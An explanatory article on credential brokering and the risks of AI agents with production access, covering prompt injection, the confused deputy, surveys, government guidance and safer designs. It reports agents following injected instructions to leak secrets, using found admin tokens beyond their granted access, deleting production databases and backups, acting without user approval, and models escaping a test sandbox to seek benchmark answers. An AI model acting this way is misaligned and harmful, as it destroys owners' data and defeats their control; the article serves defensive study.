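# Credential Brokering for AI Agents and the Risks of Giving Them Production Access

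## Credentials, production systems and software agents

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools, such as running a command, editing a file or querying a database. Companies use agents to deploy code, respond to outages and look up live data. This work requires credentials, such as passwords, keys or tokens, for production systems, which are the systems that customers depend on. Security teams have long kept those credentials from most people and programs. Credential brokering lets an agent use a production system while a separate service keeps the credentials secret.

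### Production systems and the credentials that open them

Production is the live system. Virginia's state IT agency, VITA, defines it in its glossary entry *Production* as the environment where real users run the software to get their tasks done. Engineers first try changes in test or staging copies, which differ from production mostly in how much harm a mistake can do. Deleting a table in staging may waste an afternoon, but deleting the same table in production may erase customers' orders.

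A credential is a password, key or token that proves to a service that a request is permitted. The simplest is the API key, a long string that a service issues to a customer and that the customer's program sends with every request. (An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs.) Many API keys never expire, and many give access to a whole account. Services also differ in where they require the key to appear in a request. Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) describe a call that failed for this reason in *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, where they test a credential vault made by their company, Corvic AI. The vault put the key in a header, a labeled line that precedes the body of a request, but the St. Louis Federal Reserve's economic data service required it in the web address.

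OAuth is a standard that lets the owner of an account authorize a program to act on the account without giving it the password. Once the owner approves the request, an authorization server issues an access token, which the program presents to the server that holds the data. Jones and Hardt (2012) explain in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* that the token represents a scope, meaning the actions and resources it permits, and a duration. Their sample token lasts 3,600 seconds. A server rejects an expired token with error code 401 and a token whose scope is too narrow with error code 403.

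Their standard covers bearer tokens, which work for whoever presents them. A request that carries one looks like this:

```
GET /orders/1042 HTTP/1.1
Host: api.example.com
Authorization: Bearer 7fQ2-kd81.ZxT4
```

The program asks for order 1042, names the server, and attaches the token. Nothing in those three lines shows who sent them. Anyone who copies the last line into their own request gets the same answer until the token expires or someone revokes it. An ordinary API key works the same way. Jones and Hardt also describe putting the token in the web address, but they advise against it because servers are very likely to log the address.

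A cloud role is a named set of permissions at a cloud provider, with no password or key of its own. On Amazon's cloud, a person or program assumes the role and receives temporary credentials for that session, according to AWS's *IAM roles*. A company can also attach a role to a rented server. AWS's *Temporary security credentials in IAM* explains that the temporary credentials are then available to every application on that machine. Engineers therefore don't have to store a long-lived key there, but an agent running on the server can get the role's permissions even if nobody considered the agent when setting up the role.

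### Why few people hold production access

Security teams restricted production access well before agents existed, and only partly because they distrusted engineers. In the chapter *Design for Least Privilege*, Google engineers Barrett, Joyner and colleagues ask readers to picture the worst mistake that someone with their access could make. They point out that a tired engineer typing commands by hand during an outage can make things worse with a single typo. Engineers also fall for phishing emails, which can give a stranger the same access they have.

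The standard answer is least privilege, the rule that each person or program gets only the access its task requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) is the classic statement of the rule, which it applies to programs as well as users. Saltzer and Schroeder's main reason for the rule was that it limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves fewer programs to examine when somebody misuses a privilege. They paired it with complete mediation, the rule that the system must check every access to every object for authority. They were wary of systems that save time by remembering an earlier check, since the authority may have changed. A credential that an agent receives once and then uses many times does not fit either rule very well.

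Separation of duties divides a sensitive job among several people so that no one can abuse it alone. For example, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) says in *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* that the people who administer access controls should not also administer the audits. For the most dangerous commands, NIST describes a stricter form that requires two authorized people to approve a command before it runs, though it warns organizations to consider cases where safety demands an immediate response. Saltzer and Schroeder's two-key rule is similar. They wrote that if different parties hold the two keys, no single accident, deception or breach of trust is enough to defeat the protection. Deception is especially relevant to AI agents because text can easily mislead a language model.

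Access can also be set to expire. Google (2024) reports that engineers eligible for a powerful role in its production services must give a reason and get a colleague's approval before using it, and that the grant typically expires in less than a day. Most work goes through what Google calls safe proxies, tools that run only a fixed set of commands and require a second person's approval for the risky ones.

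Finally, audit means recording what people did with their access and having someone read the record. Barrett and colleagues stress that a log's usefulness depends on its detail. A reviewer can learn a good deal from an entry for each command, but almost nothing from one showing only that an engineer opened an interactive session. Saltzer and Schroeder doubted that recording could replace prevention, since a clever attacker may erase the traces.

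Google concedes that removing all access may not be workable, because its engineers have to maintain the services they are responsible for. It also keeps a set of emergency keys offline in case everyone is locked out. Companies face the same tension between restricting access and getting work done when an agent requests access.

### The parts of an agent, and where a secret ends up

An AI agent is built around a model, which takes in text and produces text. The harness is ordinary code that calls the model in a loop and passes on its tool calls. Tools are the functions the agent uses to interact with anything else. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) divides them into retrieval tools, which fetch information, and execution tools, which change something. The agent's code usually runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain mistakes.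 Many agents also have memory that persists between sessions.

The harness sends the model a task and a list of tools. The model replies with a tool call, such as a database query. The harness carries it out, often inside the sandbox, and adds the result to the context, which is the text the model reads at its next step. This loop then repeats. The model never connects to the database itself, so in principle only the code that does needs the password. But whatever a tool prints goes into the context, including any secrets in the output.

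If an engineer gives an agent a database password in an environment variable (a named value that a program inherits when it starts) or a configuration file, any code in the sandbox can usually read it, including code the model has just written. If the agent then lists its environment variables to diagnose a connection error, the tool result puts the password in the model's context. The harness saves the conversation and logs the tool call, which makes two more copies. A note about the fix may carry the password into the agent's long-term memory. The model may also write a script containing the password, and the next failed connection may print it in an error message.

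Users can also expose a key more directly by pasting it into the chat. Kenney and colleagues list the places where copies can end up (context, conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages) and observe that their designers built them for retention and retrieval, not secrecy. Deleting one copy leaves the rest, so the remedy is usually to revoke the credential and issue another. People also left secrets in code before they used agents. Kenney and colleagues cite a count by GitGuardian, a secret-detection vendor, of nearly 24 million hardcoded secrets in public GitHub commits during 2024, though they caution that the figure does not show how many still worked.

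### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

In a prompt injection, text that an agent reads gets it to follow an attacker's instructions. Willison, who coined the term, gives the example in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) of a user who asks for a summary of a web page. The page contains an instruction to fetch the user's private data and email it to an attacker, and there is a good chance that the model will follow it. Email is an even easier route, since anyone can write to an assistant that reads its owner's inbox. UT Austin teaches the problem with the example of a coding agent that is asked to review a proposed change. The project's README file contains instructions to drop the review, read a secret and upload it. Kim and colleagues call such cases indirect injection. In direct injection, the attacker controls part of what the user types.

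Prompt injection is possible because everything the harness sends, from the user's request to the contents of a stranger's web page, reaches the model as one sequence of text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers largely solved SQL injection by sending commands and data separately, but language models have no such separation. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the agency as thinking it "very possible" that nobody will ever fully mitigate prompt injection. Developers can lower the odds of a successful attack by training a model to favor its user's instructions, marking outside text as data or scanning for attacks. But Willison argues that catching 95% of attacks is a failing grade in security, because an attacker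 can reword a blocked attack and try again.

NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* treats prompt injection as exploiting an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase draws on Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), a brief story, which he calls "nearly true", about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time.

The compiler, a program that translates source code, kept statistics on its own use in a file in a system directory called SYSX. To let it write that file, the engineers gave it permission to write anything in SYSX. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. The company's billing records were in SYSX too, and one user who had learned the billing file's name told the compiler to send the debugging output there. The user had no permission to write to the billing file, but the operating system checked the compiler's permission and let it overwrite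 the file.

Hardy found no faulty line of code. He concluded that the problem arose because the compiler had authority from two sources, its own license and the user who ran it, and had no way to specify which one to use. The compiler was a confused deputy, a program that is led to use its own legitimate authority for someone who lacks that authority. Tymshare first added a command for switching between the two authorities, but this made the system more complicated and soon proved insufficient. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. A user who supplied the destination would then also have to supply permission to write there.

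An agent that reads untrusted text while holding authority closely fits this description. It has its company's permission to query a database or deploy code, and it takes direction from whatever is in its context. It sends requests with the same credential whether it is acting on a sentence from its user or one from a support ticket, so the database cannot distinguish the two. The writer of a support ticket can supply a whole plan, whereas Tymshare's user could give the compiler only a file name. A programmer can also rewrite a compiler to state which authority it is using, but a model cannot reliably tell whose instruction it is following. The Record, a cybersecurity news outlet, reports that the traditional fixes for confused deputies do not apply to language models. That seems right for the model itself, though it leaves open what the code around the model can enforce.

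### Three kinds of failure

Discussions of agent security often run together three failures that call for different remedies.

An attacker who steals a credential can use it from another machine, even after the agent has stopped running. The attacker might find the credential in a log or a repository, or use prompt injection to make the agent send it out. If it is a long-lived bearer token, the attacker can keep using it for months.

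An agent can also use a secret it was never meant to have. If its own credential does not permit a step, it may search the disk, find an administrator's key in a forgotten configuration file and use that instead. This can happen without an attacker and without the key leaving the company. It happens when a company applies least privilege only to the credential it gives the agent and leaves others where the agent can reach them.

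The remaining failure is misuse of access that the agent properly holds. For example, an agent allowed to delete old records might delete current ones because it followed injected instructions or misread the task. The agent is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense only if it followed injected instructions, because a misreading does not serve anyone else's purposes. This category also includes misuse of a token with a wider scope than the task needs, provided that someone gave the agent the token for its work.

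Hiding the secret from an agent does little to prevent misuse. Kenney and colleagues note that an agent that holds no secret can still carry out a destructive operation that its access permits. They scored threats on a scale that runs to 25, before and after adding their company's vault. The score for a secret pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for an over-privileged connection fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are a vendor's judgments about its own product, not measurements. Still, the difference between the two reductions follows from the mechanism, because a valid token with write access can still write wherever it is stored.

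A single incident can involve all three failures. For example, injected text might cause an agent to search for keys, use one to read a customer database, and then email the key to the attacker.

### Credential brokers and four views of agent access

A credential broker is a service that sits between an agent and the systems it uses, and holds the credentials those systems require. The broker either attaches these credentials to the agent's requests or issues temporary ones in their place.

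People who accept all of this still disagree about what to do, though their proposals overlap more than their arguments suggest. The most cautious would have companies limit agents to low-risk work, so that a stolen secret or a foolish command can do little harm. Others would let agents into production but keep the secrets in a separate broker, which adds the real credential to a request only after it has left the sandbox. A third group favors short-lived credentials tied to the agent's own verifiable identity, which soon become useless to a thief and let a reviewer see which agent did what. A fourth would have software outside the model check every action before it runs, because a valid credential shows only that the agent may use a system, not that anyone wanted this particular command.

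## Why companies give agents access to production

Companies give agents production access mostly to save engineers' time. Microsoft sells Azure SRE Agent, an agent for handling outages (SRE stands for site reliability engineering, the job of keeping a service running). Its documentation describes an engineer who already knows what is wrong but still has to find the right page in a control panel, confirm the choice, wait and check the result. "The investigation took five minutes. The fix takes another ten," Microsoft writes. An agent that is only allowed to give advice leaves those ten minutes of work to the engineer.

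Some engineers already give agents their own credentials. In *I trust my coding agents with production secrets now*, Gold (2026) writes that his agents have his private keys for remote servers, login tokens for two AI services and an email password. He has run servers for decades and now builds AI infrastructure. He keeps the secrets in a password vault, and the agents generally use them without seeing their values.

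### Four kinds of production work

Like an engineer, an agent diagnosing an outage needs to read logs (records of what each program did), metrics (measurements such as memory use) and configuration (the settings a system runs with). A test copy of the system often doesn't help because it doesn't have the fault. Memory may run out only under real traffic, or someone may have changed a setting by hand on one live server. Amazon's diagnostic product, AWS DevOps Agent, gets its read access through cloud roles. AWS warns customers that the permissions on those roles are the only real limit on what the agent can reach, because the application map it displays is incomplete.

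Fixing an outage means restarting a service, rolling it back to an earlier version or deploying a corrected one. An agent needs permission to make these changes in production, because restarting a test copy doesn't restore service for customers. In June 2026 Amazon Web Services published *AIDevOpsAgentActionsPolicy*, a ready-made set of permissions for its agent. The policy listed ten changes, including updating a running service, changing a function's settings and modifying a database server.

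An employee who wants to know which customers a faulty update charged twice needs the real orders, because a test database usually contains old or invented ones. Querying live data can require more than read access, even though it seems safer than changing it. Classmethod's *I investigated the IAM permissions of DevOps Agent as of July 2026* (2026) describes an attempt to let Amazon's agent use Athena, a service that runs queries over stored files. Customers could give the agent permission to run queries, but it couldn't retrieve the results because it lacked permission to write to the storage area where Athena puts them.

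Agents also act for customers in business software, for example by issuing a refund or changing a booking. This requires write access to customer records, often through an OAuth token, and the real records are in production. *Only 16% of enterprises effectively govern AI agent access to core systems* (Çıtak, 2026) reports on a survey by Cybersecurity Insiders and Saviynt, a company that sells access management. The survey found that 71% of organizations used AI tools that reach core business systems such as Salesforce, and 16% governed that access effectively. *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers a survey by EY and Oxford Economics of 1,754 senior business and government leaders, 41% of whom said their organizations let agents make or approve material business decisions.

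### What an incident-response agent may do

Azure SRE Agent, for example, combines these permissions in one product. Azure, Microsoft's cloud, gives the agent a managed identity, which works much like a cloud role. The customer then picks one of two permission levels and the groups of cloud resources the agent will look after.

The lower level, which Microsoft calls Reader, lets the agent view resources, query logs and see metrics. The name is slightly misleading, because at either level the agent can also close alerts and change monitoring settings across the customer's whole subscription, which may contain many groups. The higher level, Privileged, also lets the agent modify the kinds of resources it finds in the chosen groups. If the agent lacks permission for a step, it can ask an administrator to let it use theirs for that one operation.

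The agent can run almost any command in Azure's command-line tool that those permissions allow. Microsoft blocks all delete commands, and it blocks all commands for Key Vault, Azure's store for secrets, so that the agent does not expose credentials. It also stops the agent from changing resources that the customer has locked as read-only. These blocks prevent some of the worst outcomes, but an agent can still cause an outage by restarting the wrong service or misconfiguring one.

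The run mode determines whether a person has to approve the agent's changes first. In Review mode, the agent proposes a change to Azure and waits for an administrator to approve or deny it. In Autonomous mode, it makes the change and reports afterward. Microsoft recommends Review for production incidents and suggests watching the agent's proposals for two to four weeks before letting it handle familiar cases alone. However, incident response plans default to Autonomous, so if a team grants the higher permission level and doesn't change the default, the agent will change production without approval. Even in Review mode, the agent can send emails, post messages and query outside data sources without approval, because the approval buttons cover only operations on Azure itself.

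Microsoft illustrates the product with an invented incident. At 3:47 a.m. an alert reports high memory use on a live service. The agent finds that memory use has been climbing since 1:30 and has reached 94%, that nobody has deployed anything recently, and that a restart solved a similar problem in January. It recommends another restart. Someone approves, and memory use falls to 42%. Microsoft says this happens "while you sleep", but the example uses Review mode, so somebody has to be awake to approve the restart. The example shows why there is commercial pressure to make agents autonomous, since an agent saves much less if it has to wake an engineer.

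Amazon's agent has gained authority quickly. In December 2025, AWS was advising customers to give it read-only permissions. Customers can connect the agent to their ticketing systems, and a support ticket then triggers an investigation automatically, according to AWS's *Autonomous incident response*. Outsiders who can write those tickets could therefore attempt a prompt injection.

On August 25, 2026, the agent gained the ability to make changes. Takayama (2026), in *I tried executing a mitigation plan using resource change operations*, found that the ready-made policy, which had previously named ten changes, now permitted nearly everything except operations on identities and credentials. AWS describes this as an upper limit. Each operation must be on a list that AWS maintains, and an operator must approve every change. The agent then receives temporary credentials for that operation only.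 It refuses to delete resources even if the operator approves.

Takayama tried this on two staged faults. First he removed a network rule so that an application could not reach its database. The agent planned a repair that required a change not on AWS's list, so it could not carry it out. In the second test a network route was missing, and the agent restored it once he approved. Two tests are too few to show how often the agent finds the right repair, but the first shows that a narrow list of permitted changes can block useful repairs as well as harmful ones.

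### Capability and adoption in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer, harder tasks, and that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. Few outages would take an engineer 27 hours to fix, so the length of the work is no longer a good reason to think that agents can't fix them.

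A company will want an agent to succeed far more than half the time before letting it change a customer database, although models do better on shorter tasks. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most real work draws on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with existing code. It compares the human completion times to those of a new hire rather than someone who knows the project. During an outage, an engineer may need that unwritten knowledge to recognize that a strange-looking setting is deliberate. Models are also weaker at tasks that need judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

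Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and so is hardly a typical company, shows how far a company can go in using agents. In its October 2026 filing for a stock-market listing, it disclosed that Claude wrote over 90% of its code contributions in September (Ducellier, 2026, *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude*). About 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work there in August (Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*). Agents can write code without production access, since a person can still review and deploy it. But when agents write most of the code, manual deployment becomes the slow step, and a company has more reason to automate that too.

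The most direct survey evidence on agents changing production comes from VentureBeat, a technology news outlet, which questioned 140 of its readers and panel members in August 2026. Slightly over half had the final say on buying AI for their organizations. Plumb (2026), in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*, reports that 27% already let some low-risk agents deploy changes without human review. Another 20% were working toward this within a year, 35% ruled it out for the foreseeable future, and 16% had no autonomous agents.

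In that survey, the share of organizations with autonomous agents that allowed unreviewed changes or were building toward them fell from 75% in July to 56% in August, while the share expecting to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. Plumb cautions that respondents chose to take part and that the two months had separate groups, so the drop may not hold for companies in general. A month is also a short time for such a large shift in opinion. Of the respondents whose organizations test AI features before release, 61% had seen at least one pass its tests and then fail in front of customers within the past year, which suggests a reason for caution. Companies want agents in production because it has faults that tests miss, but for the same reason a tested agent can still do damage there.

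Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, reports a similar figure from a larger survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers. Roughly three in ten would let an agent run a security investigation or change production without anyone checking its work.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals in January 2026. Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* reports that agents interacted with online business software at 49% of their organizations, with cloud infrastructure at 44% and with data platforms at 37%. These figures count any access, including read-only access. Together, the surveys suggest that many companies let agents into production systems, and that perhaps a quarter to a third let them change something there without a person's review.

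### Zero Touch Production and why agents do not fit it

Giving agents access to production is a reversal for large operators, which had spent years removing direct human access. Google did this with a system called Zero Touch Prod, which two of its engineers presented at a conference (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019). Every change to production must come from automation, pass a software check beforehand or go through an emergency route that leaves an audit trail. The safe proxies described earlier are part of the same system.

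Besides typos and attackers, the two engineers worried about a colleague pasting a command into the wrong window or writing a quick script that deletes data on every machine instead of a few. The risk grows with the number of people who have access. If each of *n* engineers independently has a probability *p* of causing a major outage, the chance of at least one is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

As an example, Czapiński and Wolafka assume that *p* is 0.1%. The chance is then just under 1.4% for a team of 14 engineers and over 75% for a company with 100 such teams. They also analyzed a sample of Google's own reports on past outages and estimated that Zero Touch Prod could have prevented or softened about 13% of the outages within its remit.

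Google trusted automation more than people because, according to Czapiński and Wolafka, automation's mistakes are easier to fix. An engineer corrects a faulty script once, whereas people join and leave a team, and each newcomer can repeat an old mistake. Colleagues can also read a script before it runs to see what it will do.

An agent, like other automation, runs commands that no person types, but it has neither of those advantages. The agent composes its commands while it works, so nobody can review a complete list of them in advance. Microsoft presents this as an improvement over scripts, which it calls rigid, because its agent might respond to the same symptom by restarting a service in one case and adding capacity in another. Engineers also cannot fix an agent's mistake permanently. A new instruction makes the mistake less likely, but the agent may repeat it in a slightly different situation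 or after a change of model.

Under Google's rule, then, an agent is closer to an engineer at a keyboard. The formula applies to agents too, and a company can add them much faster than it can hire engineers. If each agent has the same 0.1% chance of causing a major outage, 3,000 agents would bring the chance of at least one to about 95%. That figure assumes the agents' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for copies of one model. Shared weaknesses would lower the chance of at least one outage but make it more likely that many agents fail in the same way at once.

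Other parts of Zero Touch Prod suit agents better because they work without anyone predicting what the agent will try. Google's safety checks can block an attempt to stop a service that customers are using, and its rate limits keep a change from reaching every machine at once.

Engineers have limited time and can't always predict what production will need, especially during an incident, according to a speaker at IT Revolution, which runs technology conferences. Companies therefore can't easily avoid the risks of agents by writing more fixed automation instead. Even companies with strong security programs often have engineers who work directly in production every day, according to the summary of a 2024 talk, *The Path to Zero-Touch Production*. The best argument for giving agents access is probably that they can help with incidents nobody wrote a script for, although nobody can say beforehand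 which actions are safe in those incidents.

### Does refusing access make people share their keys?

Security teams object that agents make mistakes like people do, but much faster, and that text from a stranger can redirect them. In the Cloud Security Alliance's survey, 81% of respondents agreed that prompt manipulation could lead an agent to reveal credentials. Most also agreed that agents often receive more access than their tasks require. Security teams also doubt that companies will tighten this access later. Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio told Zorz that organizations plan to restrict an agent once they understand it better, "but that day rarely comes." Some government agencies have likewise advised companies to limit agents to low-risk work.

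Advocates of access reply that refusing it doesn't keep agents out, because employees under pressure to finish a project will give the agent their own keys, and the security team will then know less than if it had approved a proper route. Ev Kontsevoy, chief executive of the access-management company Teleport, similarly argues in TechRadar's *Overcoming the biggest blocker to AI production* that teams under pressure to deliver fall back on granting agents broad privileges. He accepts that security concerns are stalling projects "with good reason", and mentions an agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. Teleport sells an alternative to granting broad privileges, so he has a commercial interest in the argument.

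There is decent evidence that people share credentials with agents. Okta, an identity company, commissioned a survey of 292 executives and 492 knowledge workers. Its report, *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026), puts the share who give AI tools their logins and passwords at 16%. The Cloud Security Alliance found that 31% of organizations let agents operate under a human user's identity and 43% use a shared or generic account. Those organizations permit the practice, so the Alliance's figures don't measure employees getting around a ban.

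The evidence that refusals cause the sharing is much weaker. Neither survey compares companies that block agents with companies that offer an approved route, which is the comparison needed to support the reply. Gold gives his agents his keys because he trusts them, and he doesn't describe anyone refusing him access. Kent C. Dodds, whose company sells credential storage for agents, claims more broadly in *Your engineers are handing private keys to AI agents* (2026) that every agent a team connects ends up holding real keys. If that is right, agents end up with keys whether or not the security team has refused anything.

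The most concrete evidence suggests that convenience is to blame. Help Net Security's *29 million leaked secrets in 2025* reports that GitGuardian found 24,008 different secrets exposed in configuration files for the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools and data. Developers had copied sample configurations that worked but put the key directly in a file, then deployed them.

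The advocates are therefore right that a formal ban won't keep keys away from agents, but they haven't shown that granting approved access would stop developers from pasting keys into files. If developers do this because it is the quickest way to get an agent working, they will probably continue until the approved route is just as quick. That seems far off, since setting up authentication and credentials for a typical agent takes one to ten days of engineering work at 43% of organizations in the same Cloud Security Alliance survey.

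## The case for keeping agents to low-risk work

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, joint guidance published by six government cybersecurity agencies on May 1, 2026, tells organizations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never to give them "broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems". It also suggests asking whether a task needs an agent at all, since dropping a tedious process may be safer than automating it. The Australian Signals Directorate issued the guidance with the US National Security Agency and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the UK's NCSC, and the NCSC's counterparts in Canada and New Zealand.

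An agent that repairs live servers clearly falls outside this advice, although the agencies never define "low-risk." They aren't quite consistent about the restriction either, since they limit agents to low-risk tasks in their introduction but advise beginning with such tasks and expanding step by step in their conclusion. They also recommend controls for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if agents never took any. The most sensible reading is that the restriction is a starting point. The Australian Signals Directorate itself took this view in July 2026, advising organizations to increase an agent's autonomy only as their confidence and assurance measures mature. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's edition of *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026), last modified in September, still contains the restriction.

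### Five kinds of risk

The agencies sort the risks into five categories and illustrate each with an invented incident. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. In their example, a purchasing agent has broad access to a company's finances, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over a minor tool in the agent's workflow gains all of that access and uses it to approve payments. The logs look normal because the requests came under the agent's own identity.

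Design and configuration risks come from a careless setup. For example, if a system checks a support agent's permissions only at startup, an attacker can exploit an approval that should have lapsed. Behavior risks arise when an agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended. An agent told to keep a server running might turn off security updates because they require a reboot.

The other two categories matter most when several agents work together. Structural risks are failures that spread through connected agents and tools, such as when one agent invents a fact and the next acts on it. Accountability risks arise when the cause of a failure is hard to find afterward, such as when a wrong payment results from decisions by several agents with separate logs.

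The agencies warn that attackers can steal keys that organizations protect poorly, share among agents or never change. They want each agent to have its own identity and keys, and temporary credentials that expire when the job is done to replace long-lived secrets. For high-impact actions, they want an agent to receive a credential only when it needs one. The agencies don't discuss having a separate broker hold the secrets. Their advice is therefore closer to the case for short-lived, identity-based access than to the case for hiding secrets from agents, and a company could follow it while still letting the agent handle every token.

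### Why limit the loss first

One reason to keep agents to low-risk work is that nobody can yet certify how they will behave. The agencies say that security evaluations only partly capture real conditions and that small changes in wording can alter the results. They conclude that reliable validation is "nearly impossible". Agents may also act differently during evaluation, and the same prompt can produce different actions from one run to the next.

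A good track record is limited evidence that an agent is safe. Suppose an agent makes ten changes to production a day, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster. It has a 74% chance of getting through a month, or 300 changes, without one (0.999^300), even though the team should expect a disaster about every hundred days. The calculation also assumes that future changes will resemble past ones, and an attacker can make them differ by planting instructions in a support ticket.

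Some production mistakes are also difficult or impossible to reverse. In *How I Dropped Our Production Database* (2026), the engineer Alexey Grigorev describes losing the live system behind his online courses, an incident that Fortune (2026) also reported. He was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with Terraform, a tool that builds and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a record of what it has built. Grigorev had left that record on his old computer, so Terraform began building duplicates of existing infrastructure. While the agent was removing the duplicates, he gave it the old record, which listed the production system. The agent replaced the current record with the old one and then ran Terraform's command to destroy everything it listed.

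The command deleted the database, which held two and a half years of students' work, and its automated backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see and restored it 24 hours later. He blames himself, and notes that the agent had advised him to keep the two projects' infrastructure separate. He saw the agent announce the destroy command and let it proceed because the reasoning looked logical. Watching the agent didn't prevent the deletion, because he read its explanation and not the list of what it would delete.

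The expected loss from an action is *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability of a disaster and *L* is the damage it would cause. If a company can't show that *p* is small, it can limit *L* by restricting what the agent can reach and making its actions reversible. This is why the agencies put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. They expect the risks to become harder to predict and contain as agents gain authority, and they advise organizations to assume unexpected behavior until evaluation methods and standards mature.

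The agencies' advice is weak on when to give an agent more access. They recommend using continuous evaluation to decide, but they also say that current evaluations can't validate an agent reliably, and they offer no test that an agent could pass to move beyond low-risk work. The NCSC is stricter. In a blog post reprinted by New Business, it says that an agent is not ready for deployment if its owner can't "understand, monitor or contain" its actions. It also concedes that advanced AI models are notoriously difficult to interpret, so a literal reading of its standard would exclude almost every agent.

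### Low-risk tasks with high-risk access

A task's risk is hard to judge from its description. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) describes an AI assistant in Australia that was booking gym classes for its user, a task few people would have called dangerous. The assistant removed another customer from a waiting list without the user's approval and could not reverse the removal.

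A more damaging case happened at Railway, a company that hosts applications and databases. Mahmoud Abdelwahab of Railway explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* (2026) that a customer's agent was trying to fix an unrelated problem when it decided that a deletion would help. It found a long-lived token on the customer's machine that gave access to everything in the account, and used it to delete a production database.

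A task is therefore low-risk only if the agent can't reach anything valuable while doing it. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the NCSC told organizations in its interim advice of August 2026 to count API keys, OAuth grants, SSH keys (which give access to remote servers) and logged-in sessions as part of an agent's "blast radius", meaning everything a failure could damage.

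Even a sandbox may not limit what an agent can reach. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a test in which OpenAI asked its models to solve a cybersecurity benchmark. The models used a previously unknown software flaw to escape their test environment, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to look for the solution. OpenAI had deliberately left off the safeguards it uses in released products, so ordinary agents are less likely to do this. Still, the incident is a reason to keep valuable credentials off any machine near the sandbox.

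### Designs that limit the damage

Read-only access is the simplest way to limit what an agent can break. The agent logs in to a database with an account that can run queries but can't add, change or delete anything, and the database enforces this even if something the agent read has misled it.

A masked copy goes further by keeping the agent away from production altogether. The company copies its production data and replaces names, card numbers and other private details with invented ones, so the agent can test its work on realistic data. However, the copy soon goes out of date, and masking can remove the detail that caused a fault, such as an unusual character in a customer's name. Masking may also fail to hide who someone is if the copy keeps details such as their birth date and postal code.

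In a propose-and-approve design, the agent writes a change, a person approves it, and a pipeline applies it. A pipeline is a fixed series of automated steps for testing and deploying software. The agencies similarly recommend separating an agent that reads from one that acts. Replacing the acting agent with a pipeline is safer because a pipeline is ordinary code, and an attacker can't persuade it to do something else.

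Grigorev now uses a manual version of this design. His agent no longer runs Terraform commands, and he reads each plan and carries it out himself. The Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent Kiro deleted a production environment. According to TechTarget, Amazon neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. It blamed the incident on a misconfigured role, which it said could cause the same problem with any tool. Like Grigorev, Amazon then turned to human review, making peer review mandatory for production access.

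Backups help only if the agent can't delete them too. Railway warns in its documentation that wiping a volume, the storage that holds a database, deletes all of that volume's backups. It also advises customers to export the data separately. Grigorev now keeps backups that Terraform doesn't manage, and every night an automated job restores one and runs a query to check that it works. He also turned on deletion protection, but points out that anyone with the right permissions can turn it off from the command line. An agent with an administrator's credentials could do the same, so backups are safest in a separate account for which the agent has no credentials.

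Delayed deletion gives people time to notice a mistake. Railway's dashboard already kept deleted volumes for 48 hours, but its API deleted them immediately, and the agent used the API. Railway recovered the customer's data and then extended the delay to the API (Railway, 2026). It also began delaying the deletion of backups, which had seemed to vanish along with the database. A delay works only if someone notices the mistake in time and the agent can't cancel the delay. It doesn't protect data that an agent overwrites with wrong values, because the database doesn't treat that as a deletion.

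### A database change, step by step

Suppose an online shop wants to rename a column in its customer table from `phone` to `contact_phone`. This is a schema change, meaning a change to the structure of the database. The agent drafts three commands:

```
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN contact_phone text;
UPDATE customers SET contact_phone = phone;
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone;
```

The commands create a new column, copy the phone numbers into it and delete the old column. Under a propose-and-approve design, the work would go like this:

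| Step | Who does it | Credentials the agent holds |
|---|---|---|
| Read the table's structure | Agent | Read-only login for a masked copy |
| Write and test the commands | Agent | Full access to a disposable test database |
| Submit the change | Agent | Code repository token that can propose changes but not approve or merge them |
| Review the change | Engineer | The same repository token |
| Back up the database and apply the change | Pipeline | None for the production database; the pipeline holds that password |
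| Check for errors afterward | Agent | Read-only token for production metrics |

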